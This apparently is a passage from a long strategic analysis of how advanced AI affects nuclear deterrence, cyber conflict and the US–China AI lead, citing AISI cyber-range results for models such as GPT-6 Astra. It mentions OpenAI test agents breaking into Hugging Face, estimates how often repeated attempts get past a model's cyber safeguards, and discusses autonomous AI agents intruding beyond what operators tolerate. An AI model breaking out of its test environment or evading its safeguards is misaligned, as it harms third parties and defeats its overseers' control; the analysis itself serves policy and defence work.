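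A shared failure could also help the attacker. Suppose it attacks the enemy's command system at the same time, and a single failure there stops every surviving weapon from firing. If *q* is the chance of that failure, the chance of escaping retaliation in the 100-target example becomes

*q + (1 − q) × 0.37*

If *q* is 0.5, the chance rises from 37 to about 68 per cent. If *q* is 0.9, it rises to 94 per cent, even with no improvement in missiles or sensors. Breaking into one network might therefore help an attacker more than years of work on finding submarines.

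### Disabling the command system

Nuclear states design their command systems to avoid a single point of failure. Lalwani says the American one includes more than 150 separate systems, among them satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

Some weapons may fire even if the command system fails. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, it was apparently meant to launch the remaining missiles if sensors confirmed a nuclear attack and the system lost contact with its commanders.

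Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most uncertain threat and the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear retaliation. An attacker might disable early warning or delay launch orders, but it would probably need long-term access to the network. The defender could discover this access and treat it as the start of a nuclear war. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network. Fearon adds that disabling communications would only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

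He recommends stricter air gaps, which separate computers from outside networks, and printed tables of random codes for sending orders. These would help, but malware can cross an air gap. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive.

Other defences could be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might let more officials order a launch. It might also build a dead-hand system that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded signal to stop it. Both would make retaliation more certain, but also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Horowitz (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France have said they won't integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. But a dead-hand system could run on a simple timer, so a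 state could build one without AI.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

A near-perfect missile defence would have to track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the real warheads and destroy them in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

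AI might distinguish warheads from decoys more accurately, but it would need reliable data on a rival's decoys, and the rival could falsify its tests to corrupt that data. The rival could also use hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight, or weapons that enter a partial orbit and approach from an unexpected direction. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb delivered another way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and Fearon thinks American missile defence contributed to that decision. He also notes that smugglers move large quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders and could perhaps do the same with small nuclear devices.

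Pimpale replies that missile defence has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building missiles wins the competition. AI might reduce the interceptor's price to $100,000 by automating design, testing and administration. He supports this with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, which spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and a further 21 to 22 per cent on administration. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

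But comparing the price of one interceptor with the price of one missile is misleading, because interceptors in low orbits circle the Earth and most would be too far away when the missiles took off. If only one in 100 were close enough, the defending country would need $10 million worth of interceptors for each $1 million missile, and building missiles would again be cheaper than stopping them. Cheaper interceptors would matter more after a first strike. A defense that could stop only ten missiles would be useless against a full Russian attack, but it could block retaliation if only ten missiles were left.

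### Is the safety margin shrinking?

Well before the current AI boom, scholars argued that technology had weakened nuclear retaliation. NOSI's *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006) reproduces the summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article in which Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that mutual assured destruction was ending because the American arsenal was growing more powerful while Russia's decayed and China's stayed small. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they calculated that the chance of one American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo had risen from 9 per cent in 1985 to 80 per cent, largely because of better accuracy.

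Accurate weapons can also have lower yields. Pimpale uses Lieber and Press's work to argue that low-yield warheads could reduce deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. That might weaken the moral and political taboo against using nuclear weapons, although a president would still have to trust the estimated death toll. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that Lieber and Press repeated their warning 17 years after the first article.

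They were right that counterforce was improving, but their 2006 description of the competition is now out of date. Russia has modernised its forces and China's arsenal is growing quickly, much as one would expect from Fearon's argument about countermeasures. These efforts help preserve both countries' ability to retaliate, which is reassuring, but the arms race they involve is less so.

Academics and American policymakers also disagree about how much of an enemy's arsenal a first strike would have to destroy. Winter-Levy says most academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. By that reasoning, the chance of destroying every target is the wrong measure.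 A leader who would never accept those odds in peacetime might accept them in a crisis if nuclear war already seemed unavoidable. Fearon considers a premeditated strike unlikely for the same reasons he doubts it would work, but he takes seriously the danger of mutual fear in a crisis.

### When defences fall behind

Nearly all the countermeasures take time, so Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast AI progress would give one state an advantage with how fast its rivals could adapt. If the advantage came first, the old defences would stop working before the new ones were ready.

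Something similar may have happened in the Cold War. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States never came close to a disarming strike.

A rival could watch the United States launch thousands of interceptors and would have years to prepare, but it might not notice that American software had become much better at finding launchers in images that satellites were already collecting. Pimpale adds that a state with weaker AI might respond by building more silos and submarines, but its rival could counter each one more cheaply. The leading state would have little reason to sign a treaty giving up that advantage.

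Some defences can be put in place quickly. A new class of submarines may take more than a decade to build, but a government could send existing submarines to sea within days or weeks and put up netting and decoys within months. A state with a large, varied arsenal could probably protect enough of it this way if it noticed the danger. Britain has less room for error, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines and normally only one is on patrol. The calculation for 300 targets therefore offers Britain little reassurance, since an attacker could disarm it by finding that submarine and destroying the others in port.

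The attacker might be slow too, because it would have to test the technology, change its plans and persuade a leader to risk losing cities if the technology failed. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to attack the Soviet Union. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI's claim to have located every Chinese weapon. But Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues that leaders under stress may trust a machine over their own judgement, even though AI often sounds certain when it is wrong.

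A state might become more dangerous by trying to protect its deterrent. It might prepare to fire on the first warning of an attack, drive its launchers faster, or give more officers the authority to launch. AI could also make some of these measures less necessary. NTI (2025) lists greater confidence in warning systems and a more resilient deterrent among AI's possible benefits, but also lists new ways for a crisis to escalate.

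### What evidence would change the judgement

At present, Fearon's conclusion looks sound for the United States and Russia, and increasingly for China. It is less well supported for countries with small arsenals, and for any country unaware of weaknesses in its command system.

Sea trials would be one of the best tests. If a navy could follow nearly all of its own submarines for months while their crews used decoys and tried to escape, Geist's argument would be much weaker. Pimpale expects the United States to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation in 2028, so part of his forecast will soon be easier to check. Trials on land could test whether AI still finds launchers when the people hiding them know how it works and can change their methods.

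The figures to watch for missile defence are the full cost of having an interceptor within reach of each missile and the success rate against unfamiliar decoys. Governments could test their command systems by letting teams with the best available AI attack realistic copies of the networks. Repeated success against properly air-gapped systems would be more alarming than a modest improvement in missile accuracy, because a single successful attack on the real network could disable many weapons at once.

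Governments would keep most of these results secret, so outsiders would have to look for indirect signs. For example, Russia might move warheads from submarines to other weapons, or a nuclear state might suddenly give local commanders authority to launch. A government that did either might have learned that its retaliatory forces were less secure than others believed, or it might have been frightened by a false report.

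## Does the experience of cyber conflict still apply?

Strategists have had a similar argument before, about cyber attacks. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers could derail trains, contaminate cities' water and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Experts had been using the image for about twenty years by then, but no such attack had happened, and none has happened since. Much of today's cyber strategy relies on several sceptics' explanation of why. That explanation may not hold for AGI, because it assumed that humans would plan and carry out the attacks.

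### Why the cyber Pearl Harbor never came

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that cyberattacks don't amount to war. He used Clausewitz's definition, in which an act of war is violent, serves a purpose and is political, and he knew of no cyberattack that met all three conditions. He classed politically motivated attacks as espionage, sabotage or subversion, which means undermining people's trust in an authority. All three are much older than computers. He thought hacking might even make conflict less violent, since a saboteur can now wreck a machine without hurting the person beside it.

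In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke pointed out that the damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary. If an attacker blacks out a city but has no army ready to exploit the blackout, the victim restores the power and is left angry and alert. Cyberattacks also make poor threats. A state can parade its tanks to intimidate a rival, but if it reveals how it would enter the rival's network, the rival will fix the vulnerability. Gartzke therefore expected cyberattacks to help mainly states that were already strong enough to follow them up with force.

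Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, showed how hard it is to cause physical damage with code, although the attack had seemed to show that code could replace a bomb. The operation required years of preparation and detailed knowledge of one plant, and two governments with excellent intelligence services probably carried it out. It destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced.

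Lennart Maschmeyer later drew a general rule from such cases, which he called the "subversive trilemma". A cyber operation can be fast, powerful or well controlled, but improving one of these tends to worsen the others. Russian hackers spent months inside Ukrainian power companies before they cut off about 230,000 customers in 2015, and power was restored within hours. The NotPetya malware, which Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, did far more damage, but it also spread around the world, costing about $10 billion by the White House's estimate.

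The pattern has continued. Head Topics' *UK Cyber Chief Warns of AI-Powered Attacks on Critical Infrastructure by 2028* describes a December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid that Britain and EU members blamed on Russia's FSB security service. The attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter, but it failed.

### From deterrence to persistent engagement

American officials first tried to deter cyberattacks as they had deterred nuclear ones, by threatening punishment. These threats may have deterred the worst attacks, but they did little to stop everyday theft and meddling, as Mueller's reasoning about limited attacks would suggest.

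Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that better threats wouldn't make deterrence work there. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when no attack occurs, but on connected networks rivals are always in contact, and every software update may create a new vulnerability. A state that waits for an attack before responding gives up the initiative. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), they and Emily Goldman added that states gain more by quietly exploiting weaknesses than by coercing anyone. For example, a spy can copy the plans of a fighter jet without the owner conceding anything.

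Their remedy is persistent engagement, a continuous effort to find weaknesses before rivals do and to disrupt hostile campaigns before they cause harm. US Cyber Command adopted the idea in 2018. It has since sent teams to search allied countries' networks for intruders, and it reportedly cut off a Russian propaganda operation's internet access during the 2018 midterm elections. Critics worried that such operations would provoke escalation, but there has been little sign of it. The complaint that nobody can count the attacks these operations prevented is harder to answer.

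Governments also put more effort into denial and resilience, such as prompt software updates, backups and rehearsals for recovery. Agreements, which remain voluntary, have contributed less. Dumbacher does identify one way that hacking changed sabotage. Hacking a pipeline or a water plant is easier than bombing it, and is a much less clear signal that a wider conflict may be starting.

Most of this thinking depends on four assumptions about attackers and defenders:

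- People with the skill to mount a serious attack are scarce.
- Preparing such an attack takes months or years.
- Access is perishable, because a new password or a software update can lock an intruder out.
- Defenders usually fix known weaknesses before too many attackers exploit them.

### What AI can do on a test network

The best public evidence on whether AI has changed these comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It has models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in 3 of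 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Three successes in ten attempts are statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. But a later version of Mythos Preview improved further, finishing The Last Ones 6 times in 10. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete, 3 times in 10.

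AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the horizon would become 8 times longer at the slower rate and about 34 times longer at the faster one. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

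The evidence for these trends is weak for the longest tasks. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and it relied on experts' guesses for the length of most of its tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can no longer measure how far ahead the best models are. AISI also limited how much text each model could generate, which made the models look weaker than they are.

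AISI therefore built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted traffic and automated protection. A security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The designers did not plan a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

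According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older Astra. Both formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI spent five months preparing the range and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

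OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about its own model. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It is "Critical" if it can develop working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

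OpenAI applied its own threshold, so its assessment isn't independent, though it has little to gain from calling its product dangerous if that restricts sales. The outside evidence is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on real software and hardware, and Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite", so Critical clearly doesn't mean that Astra can break into every system.

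### What a test range leaves out

The Zero Energy range had automated protection but no security staff to investigate an alert or remove the intruder. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, turned off a security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and used software without the latest updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials.

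The NCSC's Peter Haigh therefore warned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But AISI considers its findings a lower bound, since AI could do better with a bigger budget or human guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies on their own.

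Real defenders also vary widely. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes a test in which CISA, the American cyber defence agency, used human testers to attack two infrastructure organisations at the same time with the same methods. One organisation's staff disconnected infected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. The testers still took over the main network at both, so quick reactions to individual alerts were evidently not enough.

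A simple model shows why the missing defenders matter so much. Suppose an intruder needs *T* hours to reach its goal, and defenders take *D* hours on average to find it, with an equal chance of doing so in every hour. The chance that the intruder finishes first is

*e^(−T/D)*

A defence that is good enough against people could become nearly useless against a faster AI, even if defenders detect intrusions as quickly as before. If detection takes ten days on average, a human team that needs 30 days will finish before it is detected only 5 per cent of the time, while an AI that needs 15.4 hours will do so 94 per cent of the time. Cutting average detection time to eight hours would lower the AI's chance to 15 per cent. These detection times are invented, and an AI that has to avoid notice might work more slowly than it did on Zero Energy.

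Cyber ranges also leave out politics. The exercise ends once the model controls the network, but Gartzke's argument concerns what happens after that. A successful run does not show whether a government would give up territory to get its computers back, or how long repairs would take.

### Skill, time and scale

The assumption that experts are scarce has weakened most. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking contests, ahead of 93 per cent of the human competitors. GPT-5 is now more than a year old. At the median cost of Astra, a newer model, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 successful runs against a network like Zero Energy, although real networks would presumably cost more to attack.

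Companies can refuse to sell this skill to attackers, but their safeguards are imperfect. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of test requests that try to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI monitors accounts and treats suspicious users more strictly, so repeated attempts may get an attacker caught.

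No company can monitor an open-weight model that people run on their own machines. AISI found in 2025 that these models lagged the best ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. Haigh now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The restrictions therefore give defenders some time, which helps only if they use it to fix their systems.

Preparation has become faster for some attacks, though perhaps not all. An AI can now take over an office network in hours. To cause lasting physical damage, an attacker may also need to know how a particular plant works and rehearse on similar equipment, as Stuxnet's makers reportedly did with centrifuges. Cooling Tower suggests that AI is getting better at this kind of attack too, but nobody has published a test in which a model wrecked real machinery. AI may also loosen Maschmeyer's trilemma without removing it,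 because a fast and powerful attacker is still hard to control. OpenAI discovered this when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The sceptics mostly studied one operation at a time, whereas AI could allow thousands at once. Gartzke was right that victims usually recover, but recovery depends on a country's limited supply of skilled people. In 2025 a single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the company more than $260 million in direct losses and hurt the British economy. If several hundred large employers were hit in the same week, they would compete for the same repair teams. Past recoveries are weak evidence about such an attack, since no state has had enough hackers to try one.

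### Does access still expire?

Access has always lasted longer than strategists sometimes implied. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 secret software flaws for RAND in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They found that a flaw lasted almost seven years on average before becoming public, and that outsiders discovered only about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile each year. At that rate, about three quarters of a stockpile would still be secret after five years.

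Once both sides have AI searching the same software, they will find the same flaws more often. If outsiders discovered half of a government's remaining stockpile of secret flaws each year, only 3 per cent would be left after five years. Stockpiling would then make little sense, and a government in a crisis might feel pressure to use the flaws it had before others found them.

But flaws would also become easier to replace, which weakens one of Gartzke's arguments. A state with only one way into a rival's power grid can't reveal it without losing it. If AI found new ones every week, the state could demonstrate one, let the rival close it and still make a believable threat. Cyberattacks might then become more effective for coercion than they have ever been. This is speculative, because the rival would be using AI to find and close the same openings, and nobody knows how many there are.

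### Who gains more from the same tools?

Defenders have the advantage of being able to search their own source code, test software before releasing it and scan every machine they own without hiding. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes Project DROMOS, in which the NCSC uses advanced AI to look for weaknesses in government code. The pilot found hundreds of potential problems. The NCSC is also starting Cyber Shield, a five-year programme to build automated defences on a national scale. If software contains a limited number of serious flaws, and defenders can find and fix most of them before release, AI could eventually favour defence.

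Most victims, however, have simpler problems than undiscovered flaws. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* notes that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of genuine accounts. Some systems in the energy sector are decades old and were not designed to connect to the internet.

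Attackers using AI have targeted these weaknesses. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* cites the NCSC as saying that in several incidents since September, attackers used autonomous tools to break into organisations and disrupt their work. They used AI to find, in minutes, old mistakes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, and exploited no new software flaws.

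So the assumption that defenders patch in time was already doubtful, and many got away with being slow because nobody had attacked them. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days. A large software company may manage this, but a small water utility with one technician probably can't, because even if AI finds the flaw, someone still has to shut down the pump for maintenance. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) treats AI's effect on the cost of cyberattacks as an open question.

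### Which parts of cyber strategy to keep

Rid's categories still fit the attacks that governments attribute to AI-equipped hackers in 2026, which are espionage, sabotage and crime. None has come close to defeating a country. Gartzke's distinction between doing damage and getting one's way also holds, though faster discovery of software flaws may make threats more credible. Denial and resilience look more valuable than before, because they work whether the attacker is a spy agency, a criminal or a runaway AI agent.

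Persistent engagement suits a world of constant automated attacks even better than the one Fischerkeller and Harknett described, but it may not remain as safe. They argued that rivals had learned through experience which intrusions the other side would tolerate. That learning took years and depended on officials who approved each operation. If both sides let AI agents hunt through each other's networks, an agent could carry out the kind of intrusion that its operators had spent a decade avoiding. Governments that adopt such agents should keep them out of power grids and military command systems unless a person approves each step.

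Many of the numbers in existing plans need replacing. Plans that allow days to install an update or weeks to find an intruder, or that assume only a few dozen organisations will need help at once, date from when attacks required scarce human labour. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

The belief that only strong states can mount serious attacks looks most doubtful. It may still hold for operations like Stuxnet, which need secret intelligence and special equipment, but it no longer holds for breaking into an ordinary company. Weisiger thinks cyberspace is where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin, but he expects precautions against human hackers, such as air gaps, to limit AGI too. He is probably right about the best-protected military networks. Hospitals, ports and electricity companies have fewer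 such precautions, and attacks on them could badly harm a state even if its armed forces stayed online.

AISI plans to test future models from outside and inside an improved version of Zero Energy. Strategists would learn more from a range defended by a competent security team that also had AI. If models still won nearly every time, denial would be much less likely to work. If the team stopped them, governments would have good reason to spend more on defenders and worry less about a surprise attack that disables a whole country.

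## How fast would a lead grow, and could it be used?

An AI model that can break into computer networks becomes a weapon as soon as somebody runs it. Most other military power takes years to build, so a country could be well ahead in AI without being any stronger on the battlefield. Whether its lead was decisive would depend on how far ahead it was, how fast AI was improving, and how long the country took to turn a discovery into forces that could fight. People arguing about AGI often fail to separate these three factors. For example, a "nine-month lead" usually means that one side's models reach the same test scores nine months before the other's.

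### Lead, pace and conversion

Suppose one country is four months ahead of its rival, and AI makes research ten times as fast. Four months of research then produces as much progress as 40 months once did, so the rival might face a weapon it had thought was more than three years away.

But the leader still has to build the weapon. Let *L* be its lead in months, *D₁* the time it takes to turn a discovery into working weapons with trained crews, and *D₂* the time its rival takes. If the rival makes the same discovery *L* months later, the number of months for which only the leader has the weapon is

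*L + D₂ − D₁*

A difference in how long two countries take to turn a discovery into a fielded weapon can easily matter more than a few months' lead in research. If one country makes the discovery four months before its rival and both need three years to field the weapon, the leader has it alone for four months. If the rival has better factories and needs only two years, it fields the weapon eight months before the leader. If AGI cuts the leader's time to one year while the rival still needs three, the leader has the weapon alone for 28 months.

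The formula leaves out the pace of research, which affects how much better the new weapon is but can also hurt whoever builds first. If research moved at ten times the normal pace, science would advance as much during a three-year production run as it normally does in 30 years, and the weapon would be badly out of date on delivery. The rival may also not need the same weapon if it can find a cheap way to counter the first one.

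### A century of science in a decade

In their February 2026 paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues also imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have reached the level once expected in 2130. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but the science of finding it would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of its service life. Pruet and colleagues warn that governments have nothing that prepares them for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

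The tenfold figure is an illustration, not a forecast, but it has an argument behind it. Given enough computing power and data, AI has solved one problem after another where researchers could measure success, and researchers keep finding ways to measure success on more problems. Until now, science has depended on human experts, which limited its speed and let rivals notice large efforts early. If AI did the experts' work, a government might make a major discovery inside a data centre without its rivals noticing. For example, AI might find a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical for finding submarines at sea.

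Pruet and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this argument. Nobody has confirmed such a superconductor. They found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of chemistry into 25. They also quote Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI could slow science down because researchers may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI gets good predictions out of it. OpenAI sells AI, so its illustration deserves the same scepticism as any supplier's claims.

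The example also leaves out most of the work. After AI proposed a superconductor, people would have to make it, build detectors, test them in rough seas and spread thousands of them across an ocean. A century of progress by 2040 would require all of that to go ten times faster too.

### How fast is AI improving?

Nobody tracks military science month by month, so the closest evidence is progress in AI itself. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and by 11 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*,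 2026).

Those eight points took about two months, compared with about seven at the usual rate. But one model isn't enough to establish a trend. Epoch also changed its method this year, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so scores from different editions may not be comparable.

Strategists care most about whether AI is now speeding up its own development. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had seen no sustained twofold acceleration, but newer evidence has superseded that finding. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.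 METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed a lot of the evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, from the published report. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of its summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* ("AI development is advancing ever faster").

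OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, the success rate of AI agents in the company's own laboratory rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

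OpenAI has also published how well its models predict text before they receive further training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that this ability barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. The measure does not include gains from later training, which accounted for nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those three years.

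So AI is probably speeding up research, but by something like two times rather than ten. That figure comes from a field whose experiments run on computers, where AI faces fewer physical obstacles than it would in shipbuilding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments revise plans that assume a long wait for AGI if AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. The rule is sensible, although companies would have to agree on how to measure that share.

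### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates for individual models depend partly on who is doing the estimating. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the Chinese company DeepSeek as putting its V4 model three to six months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Pro version and put it about eight months behind.

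The most recent figures are slightly larger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, then adds about two because American companies keep their best models private for longer. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap might widen to nine months as the United States tightens its controls on chips and copying.

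This gap is different from the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, though people sometimes confuse the two. The open-weight lag doesn't compare countries, since OpenAI has released an open-weight model and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Epoch AI put that lag at four months on average in the first part of 2026, but it varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of six to seven months for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

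Reporting the gap as a percentage causes more confusion. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 per cent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 per cent. Both figures can be true even if the gap is seven months, because a few points on a leaderboard may take a long time to gain.

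Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. The AI race offers a partial answer. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. By past trends, that alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese companies recover half of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Copying can work even without access to the original. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with limited public information.

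The lead would grow if the leader alone accelerated. Suppose China starts seven months behind, and American progress doubles in speed while China's pace stays the same. A year later, the United States has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and China has made one, so China would need 19 months at its own pace to reach the current American level. But American models were at China's current level only nine and a half months earlier. Published estimates usually measure the lead in this second way. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, for example, says China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. When the leader is accelerating, such estimates can make a large, fast-growing lead look small.

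China might speed up too, by using AI in its own research or by copying American models as they improve. American companies are trying to stop the copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic still expects copiers to find ways round these measures.

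Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Anthropic argues that stricter policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, says "every month counts", but an extra month matters militarily only if the leader can use it.

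### From a discovery to an armed force

Faster thinking may speed up a weapons programme surprisingly little. Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law for similar problems. If AI can speed up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, the whole programme goes faster by a factor of

*1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)*

Suppose a ten-year programme spends half its time on design, software and paperwork and half on building and testing. If AI does the desk work ten times faster, the programme still takes five and a half years, a speedup of only 1.8 times. Even if the desk work were instant, building and testing would still take five years. For the whole programme to go ten times faster, building and testing could take up no more than one of the original ten years.

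Production is slow even when the design exists. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 and didn't reach its peak of about one B-24 an hour until 1944. The B-24 had flown in 1939, so the delay came from tools, workers and constant changes to the aircraft. A factory making ten drones a month would need almost eight years to build 950, the size of the winning fleet in RAND's calculation.

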